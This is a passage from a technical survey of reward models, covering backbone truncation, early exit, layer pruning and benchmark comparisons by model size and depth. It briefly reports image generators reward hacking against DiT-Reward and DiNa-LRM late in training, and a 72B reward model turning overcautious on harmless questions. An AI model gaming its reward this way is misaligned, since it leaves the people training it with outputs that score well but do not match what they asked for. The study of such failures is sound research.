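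Going from 8 to 20 layers raised accuracy by 9.05 points on HPDv2 and by 3.1 to 3.5 points on the other sets. The hypothesis predicts this kind of unevenness, but the test sets differ in their images and raters and don't isolate particular qualities. Accuracy on HPDv2 also fell sharply after a change unrelated to depth. Training on clean images only, instead of on all noise levels, lowered it from 78.72% to 59.20%, while accuracy on HPDv3 fell only from 75.11% to 74.37%. HPDv2 may be the set where any weakness in generalisation shows up first.

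Differences in training could explain why extra layers helped DiNa-LRM but didn't help the video model beyond 16 blocks. Mi and colleagues retrained every weight in the blocks they kept, which gave a short network more freedom to adapt. DiNa-LRM used LoRA, which makes smaller changes, so it depended more on what the generator's retained layers already computed. At 12 layers, LoRA raised average accuracy by only 1.22 points over a frozen backbone, while going from 8 layers to 12 raised it by 3.42. The two studies also used different generators and modeled preferences of different breadth, so this explanation remains untested.

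Layer counts from one generator don't carry over to another. Liu and colleagues also built reward models from the first 19 layers of FLUX.1-Dev and the first 16 of Z-Image-Turbo, both much larger generators. These averaged 69.87% and 70.17%, less than the 12-layer model. They suggest that larger generators spread the relevant information over more layers, but they didn't have the computing power to search for better layer counts.

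An image generator trained against DiNa-LRM for a long time began to add people that the prompt hadn't mentioned and to drift towards an anime style. The reward model also tended to score an attractive image with small departures from the prompt higher than a plainer one that followed it exactly. Without the same experiment at other depths, we can't tell whether using only part of the backbone contributed to these faults.

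### A deeper image model with similar weaknesses

*DiT-Reward* keeps all 38 layers of its backbone, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Its head reads layers 15, 23, 28 and 37 (the top layer, counting from zero).

The layer-by-layer probes, which used HPDv3, were most accurate at layer 24. The study also sorted the layers into four groups by how similar their vectors were and tested pairs of layers. A pair with one layer from each of the first two groups reached 72.65% accuracy, more than a pair from within either group, but only 0.67 points above layer 24 alone.

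Retraining and the size of the backbone made a much larger difference.

| Backbone | What training changed | ImageReward | PickScore | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, 2.5 billion parameters | backbone and head | 57.9 | 60.9 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
| Large, 8.1 billion | head only | 57.5 | 60.9 | 78.0 | 72.3 |
| Large, 8.1 billion | backbone and head | 67.0 | 66.7 | 85.6 | 77.6 |

With a frozen backbone, the large model scored 72.3% on HPDv3, almost the same as the probe on layer 24, so a frozen model cut just above that layer would lose very little. Full retraining added 5.3 points, but a cut model might not gain as much from it, and testing that would need a separate experiment.

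In *DiT-Reward*, the larger backbone also improved accuracy by 5.8 to 9.1 points under full retraining, while DiNa-LRM gained nothing from larger generators. This may be because *DiT-Reward* uses the backbone through its last layer and DiNa-LRM stops at an earlier one, which would fit the idea that larger generators hold useful information in later layers. But *DiT-Reward* retrained the whole backbone instead of using LoRA, which could also explain the difference.

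The study then used the reward model to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and compared the reward model with HPSv3, which is based on a network that processes images and text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash judged images generated at 18 points during training.

| Judge | Before training | Average with HPSv3 | Average with DiT-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 7.18 | 7.41 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.53 | 6.61 | 7.02 |

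*DiT-Reward* led on visual quality, realism and detail at every point, but scored lower on how well images matched their prompts, by an average of 0.09 points with one judge and 0.10 with the other. This gap appeared late in training. The reward kept rising after the judges' scores had peaked, and by about step 1,020 both reward models had produced visible reward hacking. Images from the *DiT-Reward* run had muted colours and faces that didn't belong in the scene.

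*DiT-Reward* has all of its backbone's layers, so missing layers can't explain its weaker match to prompts. The study points to the head, which reads the vectors for the image but not those for the text, and to the difference between the two backbones' original training. DiNa-LRM does read the text vectors and still favours looks over prompt fidelity, so adding them may not be enough. Because the full *DiT-Reward* is weak on prompts, the same weakness in a truncated version would not be clear evidence for the hypothesis.

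### Correct reasoning read from every layer

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, tested whether a language model's inner vectors show when its reasoning is correct. They collected solutions by Llama 3.1 8B to 3,000 problems from MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. At each layer they averaged the vectors over all the tokens in a solution, compressed the result to 50 numbers and fitted a linear classifier. The classifiers were right about 80% of the time at every layer. Llama solved 47.2% of MATH problems at the first attempt in the study's main evaluation, so guessing should score only a little over 50%.

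An average of the lowest layers' vectors is close to a tally of the words and symbols in the solution, so those layers were probably not checking the mathematics. The average could reveal the topic and therefore the problem's likely difficulty. As with Choi and colleagues' probes, that would predict many failures but would not help best-of-N choose between solutions to the same problem.

SWIFT, a reward model built by Guo and colleagues, reads all the layers of a frozen backbone at once. A linear formula gives each token a reward and a weight, and the score is the weighted average of the rewards. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote 64 solutions to each MATH problem, choosing among them with SWIFT gave the correct answer 62.6% of the time, compared with 53.4% for the best conventional reward model. SWIFT had the advantage of training on solutions from the same model and dataset, but a conventional reward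 model that the team fine-tuned on such solutions reached only 50.2%.

Guo and colleagues also trained a version that used only layers 16, 24, 28 and 32. It averaged 74.5% over three mathematics datasets and three values of N, against 74.6% for the version that used all layers, although it was 2.6 points worse on MATH with 64 solutions. Using fewer layers reduces the number of parameters in the head, but the whole backbone must still run because layer 32 is the top. A third version, which used only the model's final scores for each word in its vocabulary, got 55.8% on MATH with 64 solutions. The inner layers therefore held information about correctness that a linear head could not recover from the output. It is still unknown how much of that information is in the lower half of the network.

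### Safety and truthfulness from a middle layer

The text study closest to a direct test is by Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRM*. SparseRM reads the last token's vector at one intermediate layer of a frozen language model, so its score doesn't depend on any layer above. It works as follows:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a network that other researchers trained earlier, breaks the vector into a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text.
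2. The team counts how often each feature is active for preferred and for rejected responses, and selects the 128 features that most favour each side.
3. Each selected feature corresponds to a direction in the original vector space. SparseRM measures how far the vector points along each of these 256 directions.
4. A small network turns the 256 numbers into a score. It has about 130,000 parameters and is the only part that the team trains by gradient descent.

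The researchers trained separate versions for three preferences: safe over unsafe answers, safe answers to adversarial prompts, and true answers over common misconceptions. Reading layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B gave the following pairwise accuracies.

| What the head reads at layer 31 | Safety | Adversarial prompts | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| 256 selected directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
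| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |

A frozen middle layer therefore supports good judgments of both safety and truthfulness, at least on these datasets. SparseRM was more accurate on truthfulness than four full-depth reward models that the team trained with LoRA on the same data. This comparison doesn't show that the upper layers are useless, because a method with few parameters to fit has an advantage when there are only about 1,000 training pairs. The strong results with random directions also suggest that the pairs were fairly easy to separate.

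The study compared several layers but found no consistent effect of depth. In Gemma 2 2B, layer 13, about halfway up, had the best average over the three preferences. In the 9B model, sparse autoencoders were available only for layers 9, 20 and 31, and the deepest did best overall. Differences between layers may also reflect the quality of the autoencoder at each one. The comparison didn't include a surface preference, such as length, so it can't show whether safety and truthfulness suffer more than other judgments at lower layers. The pairs also test single answers, not harm or contradictions spread over a long response.

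Accuracy on held-out pairs was an imperfect guide to how useful these reward models were. Liu, Li and colleagues used them to filter a language model's own responses before training it further. The head that read the whole vector was slightly more accurate than SparseRM on safety pairs, but the language model trained on its selections chose the safer answer in 78.7% of cases, compared with 79.9% with SparseRM and 78.1% with no filter. They found that new responses resembled the training data less in the full vector space than along the selected directions, which may explain why SparseRM worked better on them.

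### A reward channel through all layers

*Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward* describes the Reward Transformer, a narrow reward channel. At each layer, the channel combines its own vector of 256 numbers with the language model's vector and passes the result to the next layer. It outperformed a larger head on top of the backbone. The main comparison used a frozen Llama 3 8B model and measured how well the reward at each point in a response agreed with the final judgment.

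The study attributes the channel's advantage to information in the lower layers that the top layer doesn't provide. But the channel also adds a processing step at every layer, giving it many more successive steps than the four-layer head, so its advantage may come from the extra computation. Testing a channel of the same length that reads only the top layer at every step would separate the two explanations.

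The labels limit what this result shows about particular preferences. The study labeled the best and worst of five responses to each prompt using the overall score from ArmoRM, another reward model. A channel trained on these labels could improve its agreement with ArmoRM without getting better at judging honesty. The study also reported that output guided by the channel won 79.7% of comparisons with ordinary output, but ArmoRM judged those comparisons too.

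### What a direct test would need

The models differ in how much of the backbone they need and in what training changed.

| Reward model | Layers needed for a score | What training changed | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mi and colleagues | first 8 of 40 | those 8 blocks and the head | motion quality |
| DiNa-LRM | first 12 | LoRA matrices and the head | general, images |
| *DiT-Reward* | all 38 | backbone and head | general, images |
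| SWIFT | all | the head | correct answers |
| SparseRM | up to one inner layer | the head | safety, truthfulness |
| Reward Transformer | all | the reward channel | ArmoRM's overall score |

No published study appears to have cut a text reward model at several depths, retrained each version and scored it separately by type of preference. Researchers could do this with an open 32-layer language model. They could cut it after layers 8, 12, 16, 20, 24 and 28, attach a new linear head to each version and to the full model, and retrain all the weights on the same preference pairs. Nadaf notes that models of this type normalise the top vector just before the reward head, so each shortened version should do the same. Every depth needs its own learning-rate search and several training runs. Otherwise the full model might be poorly trained, as may have happened with the video generator, which could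 hide a real loss from truncation.

A 16-layer version would also have far fewer parameters than the full one. To separate the effect of parameter count from that of depth, the researchers could narrow the MLPs in a 32-layer copy until it had as many parameters as the 16-layer version, then retrain it in the same way. Another control would run the 16 layers twice, giving the model 32 steps without adding weights. If this version recovered the lost accuracy after retraining, the cut model had probably lacked steps rather than stored knowledge. Retraining is essential to this test. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) tried a related control on two ordinary language models, running the first k layers and then repeating layer k until the total matched the full depth. This made predictions worse unless the cut was within two layers of the top.

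The choice of test pairs matters as much as the choice of where to cut the backbone. For honesty, the two responses could have the same length and tone but differ in a single claim, true in one and false in the other. Some prompts should ask for the false answer, so that a reward model can't pass the test by favoring obedience over truth. For consistency, one sentence in a long response could contradict an earlier one, and the researchers could vary the distance between the sentences separately from the number of facts needed to connect them. For subtle harm, a response could contain passages that are harmless alone but dangerous together. Pairs that differ in length, fluency or openly harmful content would serve as controls. The training data must include all these kinds of preference, because otherwise a failure might result from missing data rather than limited depth.

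The subtle pairs and the controls should also have similar score margins, measured on a full-depth model from a separate training run. If researchers selected the pairs using the same full-depth model they later compared with the truncated ones, they would favour pairs on which that model happened to do well.

Suppose cutting the model at layer 16 lowers accuracy from 85% to 82% on fluency and from 85% to 77% on consistency. The important result is the 5-point difference between the two drops. With 400 pairs of each kind, the standard error of that difference would be almost 4 points if the full and cut models made errors independently, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With 4,000 pairs of each kind, the standard error would be a little over 1 point. The two models would probably make some of the same errors, which would make the estimate more precise.

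Researchers would then have to use the models to select responses or train a policy, because pairwise accuracy doesn't show how the models behave under optimisation. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that accuracy on its test set was a good guide to performance in best-of-N sampling. For reinforcement learning, high accuracy was necessary but not sufficient, and the outcome also depended on the training setup. The researchers should therefore start each run from the same policy, use the same training settings, and change only the depth of the reward model.

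## What early exit and layer removal do to language models

Researchers have removed layers from ordinary language models far more often than from reward models, and have tested the shortened models on many kinds of task. The results suggest which judgments a shortened reward model might lose first, but the evidence is indirect, because in most of the tests the model answers a question, while a reward model judges an existing answer.

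### How early exit works

*T-TAMER* (2025) divides an early-exit model into three parts: the original backbone, extra heads attached to some of its layers, and a rule for deciding whether to stop at each head. A common rule is the confidence threshold, under which the model stops at the first head that gives some answer a high enough probability.

A reward model could apply this rule to pairs of responses, using the Bradley-Terry probability as its confidence. Suppose a 32-layer reward model has an extra head at layer 8 and a threshold of 0.9. The invented numbers below are the probabilities each head assigns to the better response.

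| Pair | Layer 8 | Layer 32 | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear answer and a garbled one | 0.97 | 0.99 | stops at layer 8, correct |
| Two similar answers, one with a small error | 0.58 | 0.81 | runs all layers, correct |
| A plain true answer and a polished false one | 0.07 | 0.77 | stops at layer 8, wrong |

In the third pair, the layer-8 head gives the false answer a 93% chance of being better, so the rule stops there. The full model would have chosen the true answer, but its upper layers never run. The rule runs them only when the shallow head is uncertain, and the head may be confident in a polished false answer.

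*Performance Control in Early Exiting to Deploy Large Models* (2024) addresses the frequent mismatch between confidence and accuracy. Its method groups each head's predictions on validation data by confidence and measures each group's accuracy. The model then stops only if its prediction falls in a group whose accuracy is above the threshold.

This corrects general overconfidence, but it can still miss a rare kind of error. Suppose the layer-8 head is more than 90% confident on 1,000 validation pairs. It gets 891 of 900 ordinary pairs right, but only 49 of the 100 pairs in which the false answer is better written. Its accuracy on all 1,000 pairs is 94%, so an accuracy threshold of 92% lets the model stop early on all of them, including the 100 on which the head does no better than guessing.

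Text generation can include a safeguard against such errors. In *Experience-Driven Dynamic Exits for LLMs with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the early layers only draft the next token, and the full model accepts or rejects it. A wrong exit wastes time but doesn't change the text. Developers could add a similar check to best-of-N by having a shallow head shortlist responses and the full reward model choose among them. The full model could then reject a bad response that the shallow head overrated, but it couldn't recover a good one that the shallow head dropped.

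Scores from different exits may not be comparable. Training on pairs determines only the differences between scores from the same head, so one head's scores could all be three points higher than another's. If one response exits at layer 8 and the other at layer 32, the gap between their scores may come from a difference between the heads rather than between the responses.

Published tests of this kind of early exit on reward models, step-by-step verifiers or AI judges are hard to find, so there are no good figures for how much time it would save or which pairs it would get wrong. Some work on reasoning models uses the term differently. *S-GRPO* (2025), for example, uses it to mean cutting a model's written reasoning short, which leaves every layer running.

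### Knowledge survives longer than arithmetic

Layer pruning removes the same layers for every input. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed the block of consecutive layers that least changed the direction of the last token's vector. They then repaired the model with a little more training on ordinary web text.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and problem solving, the Llama 2 models kept most of their accuracy until about half of their layers were removed, then fell abruptly to chance. The same drop came when about 35% of layers were removed from Mistral 7B and 20% from the Qwen models. But Llama 2 70B got worse with any amount of pruning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text.

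Gromov and colleagues considered whether pruning mainly harms tasks that require long written answers. Even when they had the model write out its reasoning on MMLU, its accuracy stayed fairly flat under pruning. They took this as initial evidence that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for storing knowledge.

Retraining recovers only part of the lost mathematical ability. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, pruning reduced a Llama model's GSM8K accuracy from 79.3% to 0.9%. Retraining all the remaining weights on the original model's solutions to GSM8K training problems raised accuracy to 51.5%. Mistral reached only 11.3% after retraining, compared with 46.1% before pruning.

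Another experiment in that study is closer to a reward model's task because the answer comes from a single pass. The researchers removed one layer at a time and measured whether the model gave the right first token for sums such as (7 + 5) − 6. Removing layers near the middle of the network sharply reduced accuracy, so pruning had damaged the arithmetic itself and not just the ability to write a long solution. Removing certain layers also made models leave brackets unclosed in code, a simple failure to keep distant parts of a text consistent. The quality of news summaries declined much less.

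### Which layers are missing

In *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs*, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) removed a quarter of the layers from Llama 3.1 8B and compared several ways of choosing which to remove. Removing the last layers most closely resembles backbone truncation. Another method removed the layers that mattered least for predicting ordinary text. The team fine-tuned each shortened model with LoRA. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

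| Test | Full model | Last layers removed | Layers least needed for text prediction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.9 | 63.4 | 33.7 |
| CMMLU (knowledge, in Chinese) | 55.5 | 54.5 | 27.2 |
| ARC-easy (school science) | 81.8 | 61.7 | 72.9 |
| HellaSwag | 59.1 | 40.1 | 49.3 |
| WinoGrande (what a word refers to) | 74.0 | 62.4 | 57.9 |
| Average of all eight tests | 63.0 | 52.7 | 47.7 |

Removing the last layers lowered the average score by about 10 points, but the loss ranged from 1 point on CMMLU to 20 on ARC-easy. The other method preserved more of the ARC-easy and HellaSwag scores but lowered the MMLU score to near the 25% expected by chance. Both shortened models have the same number of layers, so depth alone can't explain why they lost different abilities.

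The format of the tests may explain part of the pattern. In the usual versions of MMLU and CMMLU, the model picks a letter, while on ARC-easy and HellaSwag it assigns probabilities to the full wording of each option. Removing the last layers may therefore have damaged word prediction more than judgment. A reward model with a new head would not need to predict words, so it might lose less on these tasks than the models in the table did.

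Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, showed that the kind of measure Gromov and colleagues used can be misleading. They proved that a layer can change the direction of a vector very little and still be essential, because later layers can amplify that change. In OLMo, an open language model, layer 16 looked unimportant by this measure, but removing it lowered accuracy by an average of 66% across ten datasets. Removing layer 14 lowered accuracy by about 41% on a mathematics dataset but only 1% on a programming one.

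Hinostroza and colleagues instead removed one layer at a time, each time testing all the remaining layers to find the one whose removal reduced accuracy on the task least. With this method, Llama 3 8B kept more than 75% accuracy on HellaSwag after losing 22% of its layers. GSM8K accuracy barely fell when they removed two layers. Some of the immediate damage that Gromov and colleagues observed may therefore have come from removing the wrong layers. Backbone truncation can't avoid this problem, because it removes every layer above the cut.

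The data used to choose which layers to remove also mattered. When the team used MMLU's training questions to choose which quarter of Llama 3 8B to remove, accuracy on MMLU fell only from 65.1% to 63.0%. When they used general web text, it fell to 28.5%. Similarly, a developer who prunes a reward model to preserve overall pairwise accuracy might remove a layer that matters mainly for honesty if few of the pairs depend on honesty.

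### Confidence can change while accuracy holds

In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed the attention part of up to 16 layers in each of five language models with 32 or 36 layers, leaving the MLPs in place. Removing eight usually lowered accuracy by less than 6 percentage points on the eight datasets they tested. They then examined calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is 90% confident on a group of questions and gets 70% right, the calibration error for that group is 20 percentage points.

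Pruning worsened calibration in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset. In 30 of the 40, calibration fluctuated in ways that accuracy did not. But the two Qwen models' calibration improved on tests of whether a text was positive or negative.

Tropeano and colleagues also tested whether explanations of a model's answers remained faithful after pruning, meaning that they still identified words the answer depended on. They deleted the words an explanation method had marked as most important and measured how far the model's confidence fell. After they removed eight attention parts from Llama 2, its accuracy on a set of yes-or-no reading questions fell only from 77.7% to 76.5%. But the average fall in confidence shrank from 0.28 to 0.11, so the supposedly important words now mattered much less. Pruning can also lower a model's confidence overall, which would shrink this measure even if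 the model still relied on the same words.

Calibration in a reward model concerns the size of the gap between two scores, which pairwise accuracy does not measure. A pruned reward model could rank as many pairs correctly as before but give polished answers far too large an advantage. The error would matter in reinforcement learning, where the size of the gap affects the updates, and in early exit, where confidence determines when to stop.

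These results probably understate the effect of truncation. Tropeano and colleagues kept the MLPs because earlier studies had found that removing them did much more damage than removing attention. Truncation removes both attention and the MLP from every layer above the cut. Many of the test inputs were also short, and attention matters more when the relevant facts are far apart.

### How much the upper layers contribute

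*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* tested the role of each layer in Llama 3.1 70B by skipping it. Skipping a layer in the second half barely affected the model's computations for later tokens, but it affected the prediction of the next token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The study concludes that the later layers mostly refine the current prediction and don't produce intermediate results for later use.

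A reward head reads only the last token, so the upper layers of a reward model may contribute little to the score at earlier positions. Developers might be able to skip those layers at every position except the last, which would save much of the computation while the last token still passes through every layer. The study skipped only one layer at a time, on ten maths problems, so skipping many at once could be much more harmful.

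The same study trained linear maps between the layers of two Qwen 2.5 models, one with 28 layers and the other with 48. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so the middle of the smaller model resembled the middle of the larger one. Cutting the larger model to its first 28 layers would therefore keep only roughly the first 58% of a process that the smaller model completes in the same number of layers. Comparisons between separately trained models may thus underestimate the harm from truncation, at least before retraining.

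Estimates of how much depth a model uses vary with the method. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* used three measures to find where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stops doing substantial new work on GSM8K, and they placed that point 75%, 93% and 96% of the way through the layers. For a smaller reasoning model, one of these measures gave 75% on everyday sentences, 7% on school maths and 89% on competition maths. The paper describes its measures as somewhat unstable, so they are a poor guide to where to cut a reward model.

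*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) concludes that most layers make small, gradual changes and don't build new abstractions on top of earlier ones. If so, removing layers might make many judgments slightly less precise, without removing the most abstract ones first.

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence that harder problems need more layers. The models read short stories about family relationships and had to work out how two people were related by combining a chain of two to ten relationships. In some of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the right answer began to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference.

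The evidence was clearer in models that the team had fine-tuned on the task, especially when they did not try to preserve general language ability during training. Reward training also adapts a network to a single task, so a reward model might learn to use its upper layers for long chains of facts even if the original language model made little use of them.

### When a middle layer is more accurate

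Later layers can also make an answer worse. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models classification examples with consistently wrong labels, then asked them to label a new item. Predictions from the early layers were about as accurate as those made after correctly labelled examples. From a certain layer onwards, accuracy fell as the models began to copy the wrong pattern.

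The researchers then switched off the late layers and averaged accuracy over 14 datasets.

| Model | Wrong labels: full model | Wrong labels: late layers off | Correct labels: full model | Correct labels: late layers off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4 | 47.7 | 65.5 | 64.0 |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0 | 44.6 | 54.2 | 53.7 |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2 | 46.1 | 61.7 | 62.2 |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so only GPT-J's 10-point gain is clearly larger than chance variation. However, Llama 2 7B's predictions at layer 19 were also better than the full model's on all 14 datasets.

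Halawi and colleagues traced much of the problem to late attention heads that copied labels from the earlier examples. Switching off five of these heads closed the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with wrong ones by an average of 39%, and barely reduced accuracy when the examples were correct.

A response that repeats a false claim several times might mislead a reward model in a similar way, and if so, removing the late layers could help. But a reward model produces a score instead of the next word, so copying may have little effect on it, and reward training could change the attention heads that do the copying.

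Curth and colleagues found that on stories with ten relationships, Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy at intermediate layers but only 10% at the last layer, where it often predicted a blank to fill in. They think this may be partly because the prompts lacked the format the model was trained on. A new reward head at a middle layer could avoid errors caused by output format.

### Choosing an answer is easier than producing one

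Tests that require a model to write an answer may exaggerate how much pruning would harm a reward model. When *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) removed eight attention parts or eight MLPs from Mistral 7B, the model did almost as well as before on multiple-choice and retrieval tasks, but its performance on writing tasks collapsed. A multiple-choice test only requires the model to rank a few options, while writing requires it to pick one token from tens of thousands at every step, and a wrong choice can spoil all the text that follows.

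Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, tracked how pruning changed a model's answers to individual questions, although they removed weights throughout the network and kept all the layers. They began with questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly both unaided and in a multiple-choice test. For 28% of these questions, the pruned model could still choose the right answer but could no longer produce it. The first token of the right answer had typically dropped from first place to third or fourth among the model's predictions in these cases. A reward model would still be right if it scored that answer above the alternative.

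The options in that test were short answers, such as dates, but a reward model often has a harder choice. Two long solutions may differ only in one arithmetic step, and the model has to do the calculation to tell which is right. Layer removal damaged the ability to calculate even when the answer was a single token. The ability to recognise false statements about well-known facts may withstand layer removal better, since performance on knowledge tests held up well when Lu and colleagues removed the last quarter of the layers. A truncated reward model might therefore still penalise simple falsehoods but miss those that take several steps to detect.

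Average accuracy could easily hide such a loss. If 50 of 1,000 test pairs require a multi-step check and accuracy on those pairs falls from 80% to 50%, overall accuracy drops by only 1.5 points.

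## Comparisons of reward models by size, depth and reasoning

Comparisons of trained reward models are most useful when they report results by category, because an average score can hide a model's inability to make one kind of judgment. Researchers have compared reward models of different sizes since at least 2020, when Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues compared models that judged summaries. Recent comparisons cover more kinds of preference and a wider range of sizes. But a model's size is a poor guide to its depth, and the experiments that vary depth while keeping the number of parameters fixed use language models, not reward models.

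### Forum votes at three sizes

Wang and colleagues trained WorldPM reward models on about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. The preferred answer in each pair was the one with more net votes, counting the asker's acceptance as an extra vote. They used Qwen2.5 backbones with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters and tracked the Bradley-Terry loss on 12 public test sets during training. The table shows whether that loss fell as the amount of training data increased.

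| Kind of test | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, off-topic or incomplete answers (3 sets) | fell | fell | fell |
| Checkable answers in code, maths, knowledge and instruction following (6 sets) | fell on none | fell slightly on two, rose on some harder ones | fell on all |
| Subjective preferences (3 sets) | no steady fall | no steady fall | no steady fall |

A model's loss can rise without more wrong rankings, because it also rises when the model becomes more confident in its existing mistakes.

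Depth can't explain why the 7B model did better than the 1.5B model on checkable answers, since both have 28 layers. The 72B model has 80 layers, but it is also much wider and probably has more factual knowledge. The results for planted errors count against a simple version of the hypothesis, that small models can't learn to detect subtle faults at all. However, some of the planted faults were easy to detect. For example, a model can often recognise an off-topic answer by comparing its subject with that of the question.

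### Length first, content later

Early in training, the reward model was right on 82% of pairs in which the preferred answer was longer, but only 57% of pairs in which it was shorter. Always picking the longer answer would score 100% and 0%, so the model was already using other evidence. As training continued, accuracy on the first group stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of data. Longer answers won more often in this dataset, so relying on length reduced the loss quickly, but the model needed many more examples to learn the exceptions.

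Larger models relied less on length. Some of the subjective test sets favour long answers, which partly explains why subjective preferences showed no trend. Wang and colleagues adjusted for this by fitting the test labels with a formula that combined the reward model's score difference with differences in length, lists, headings and bold text. After the adjustment, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on two of the three subjective sets, but more training data still brought no improvement.

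Another of their experiments shows more clearly which judgments depend on model size. They skipped the forum training and fine-tuned the original 7B and 72B language models on about 800,000 pairs from an existing preference dataset. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test | 7B | 72B | 7B, adjusted for style | 72B, adjusted for style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted factual errors | 57.0 | 77.1 | 82.2 | 85.7 |
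| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 67.6 | 78.5 | 68.0 | 79.0 |
| Maths (RM-Bench) | 76.0 | 87.5 | 76.6 | 87.8 |
| Choices by chatbot users | 65.5 | 67.6 | 66.2 | 68.1 |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | 66.8 | 63.7 | 62.9 | 60.5 |

On planted errors, the adjustment reduced the gap between the two sizes from 20 points to 3.5. The smaller model had apparently detected many of the errors but given too much weight to style. The adjusted scores are probably too high, because the formula could use any link between style and correctness in the test set. On knowledge and maths, the same adjustment left gaps of about 11 points, so the smaller model probably lacked the facts or the ability to do the calculations. Better training pairs or a different head might correct an excessive preference for style, but neither would supply missing facts.

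The smaller model did slightly better on harmlessness. In the forum-trained models, loss on the harmlessness set also fell at 1.5B, levelled off at 7B and rose at 72B. Wang and colleagues suggest that the largest model had become too cautious about harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as questions about weapons in a game. Its ability to recognise truly harmful content did not decline in the same way, so the low score seems to reflect the model's preferences rather than a lack of capacity.

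### The same data at several sizes

*RewardBench 2* tests several of these judgments separately. In most categories, a reward model has to score the one correct response above three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. The factuality category includes answers from models instructed to add subtle mistakes. Two language models checked each answer, and the researchers dropped it if the two disagreed. The test therefore leaves out answers with errors that only one checker detected, and it could count an answer as correct if both missed its error. The safety category mostly tests whether the reward model prefers a refusal to a harmful reply, so it provides little evidence about harm that depends on combining facts from different parts of an answer, and no category tests consistency across a long text.

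The *Skywork-Reward-V2* models share a training set of 26 million preference pairs. The table lists their scores alongside each backbone's number of layers and width (the length of its residual-stream vectors). The layer counts and widths come from the published model configurations.

| Backbone | Layers | Width | Factuality | Safety | Precise instructions | Maths | Off-topic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
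| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 60.9 | 87.3 | 45.6 | 59.6 | 89.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 1,024 | 58.2 | 84.4 | 40.0 | 71.6 | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 2,048 | 65.8 | 89.1 | 45.0 | 72.7 | 88.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28 | 3,072 | 76.2 | 93.1 | 45.6 | 69.4 | 96.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 84.6 | 96.7 | 66.2 | 77.6 | 98.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 2,560 | 77.3 | 92.2 | 46.2 | 73.2 | 96.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 4,096 | 79.8 | 94.0 | 49.1 | 77.0 | 96.4 |

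Three of these models have 28 layers, yet their factuality scores range from 58.2 to 76.2. The 16-layer model scores higher than the narrowest 28-layer model in every category except maths, where Qwen models tend to be strong. Differences in width and pretraining can therefore outweigh a large difference in depth.

Within the Qwen3 family, the smallest model scores 21.6 points lower than the largest on factuality, 17.0 lower on off-topic answers and 9.6 lower on safety. These drops support the idea that factual judgment suffers first only when they are measured in points. In relative terms, factual errors roughly double from the largest model to the smallest, while mistakes about off-topic answers become almost six times as common.

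Qwen3-4B has eight more layers than Qwen3-1.7B, while its vectors are only a quarter longer. It scores 11.5 points higher on factuality, the largest such gain between neighbouring Qwen3 sizes. But it also scores 8.1 points higher on off-topic detection, and only 0.5 points higher on maths, which should benefit from more successive steps. It also has more than twice as many parameters, so this comparison is weak evidence that depth helps with factual judgment in particular.

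*RewardBench 2* also compared 32-layer models of 8 billion parameters with 80-layer models of 70 billion, using the same mixture of training data. One pair started from Llama 3.1 Instruct and the other from Tulu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 with different post-training.

| Category | Llama: 8B | Llama: 70B | Tulu: 8B | Tulu: 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 74.3 | 81.3 | 73.3 | 80.8 |
| Maths | 61.7 | 69.9 | 57.9 | 67.8 |
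| Safety | 89.6 | 88.4 | 89.8 | 86.9 |
| Precise instructions | 44.4 | 41.9 | 38.8 | 36.9 |
| Off-topic answers | 90.7 | 86.5 | 88.9 | 77.8 |

In both pairs, the larger model did better on factuality and maths, which agrees with the WorldPM results, but worse in the other three categories. The researchers tried far more training settings on the small models and reported the best run for each combination, so the table probably understates the benefit of size. Even in maths, size made less difference than the choice of backbone. A 7B Qwen2.5 model with 28 layers, trained on the same mixture, scored 71.6 on maths, more than either 70B model.

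### What better data can replace

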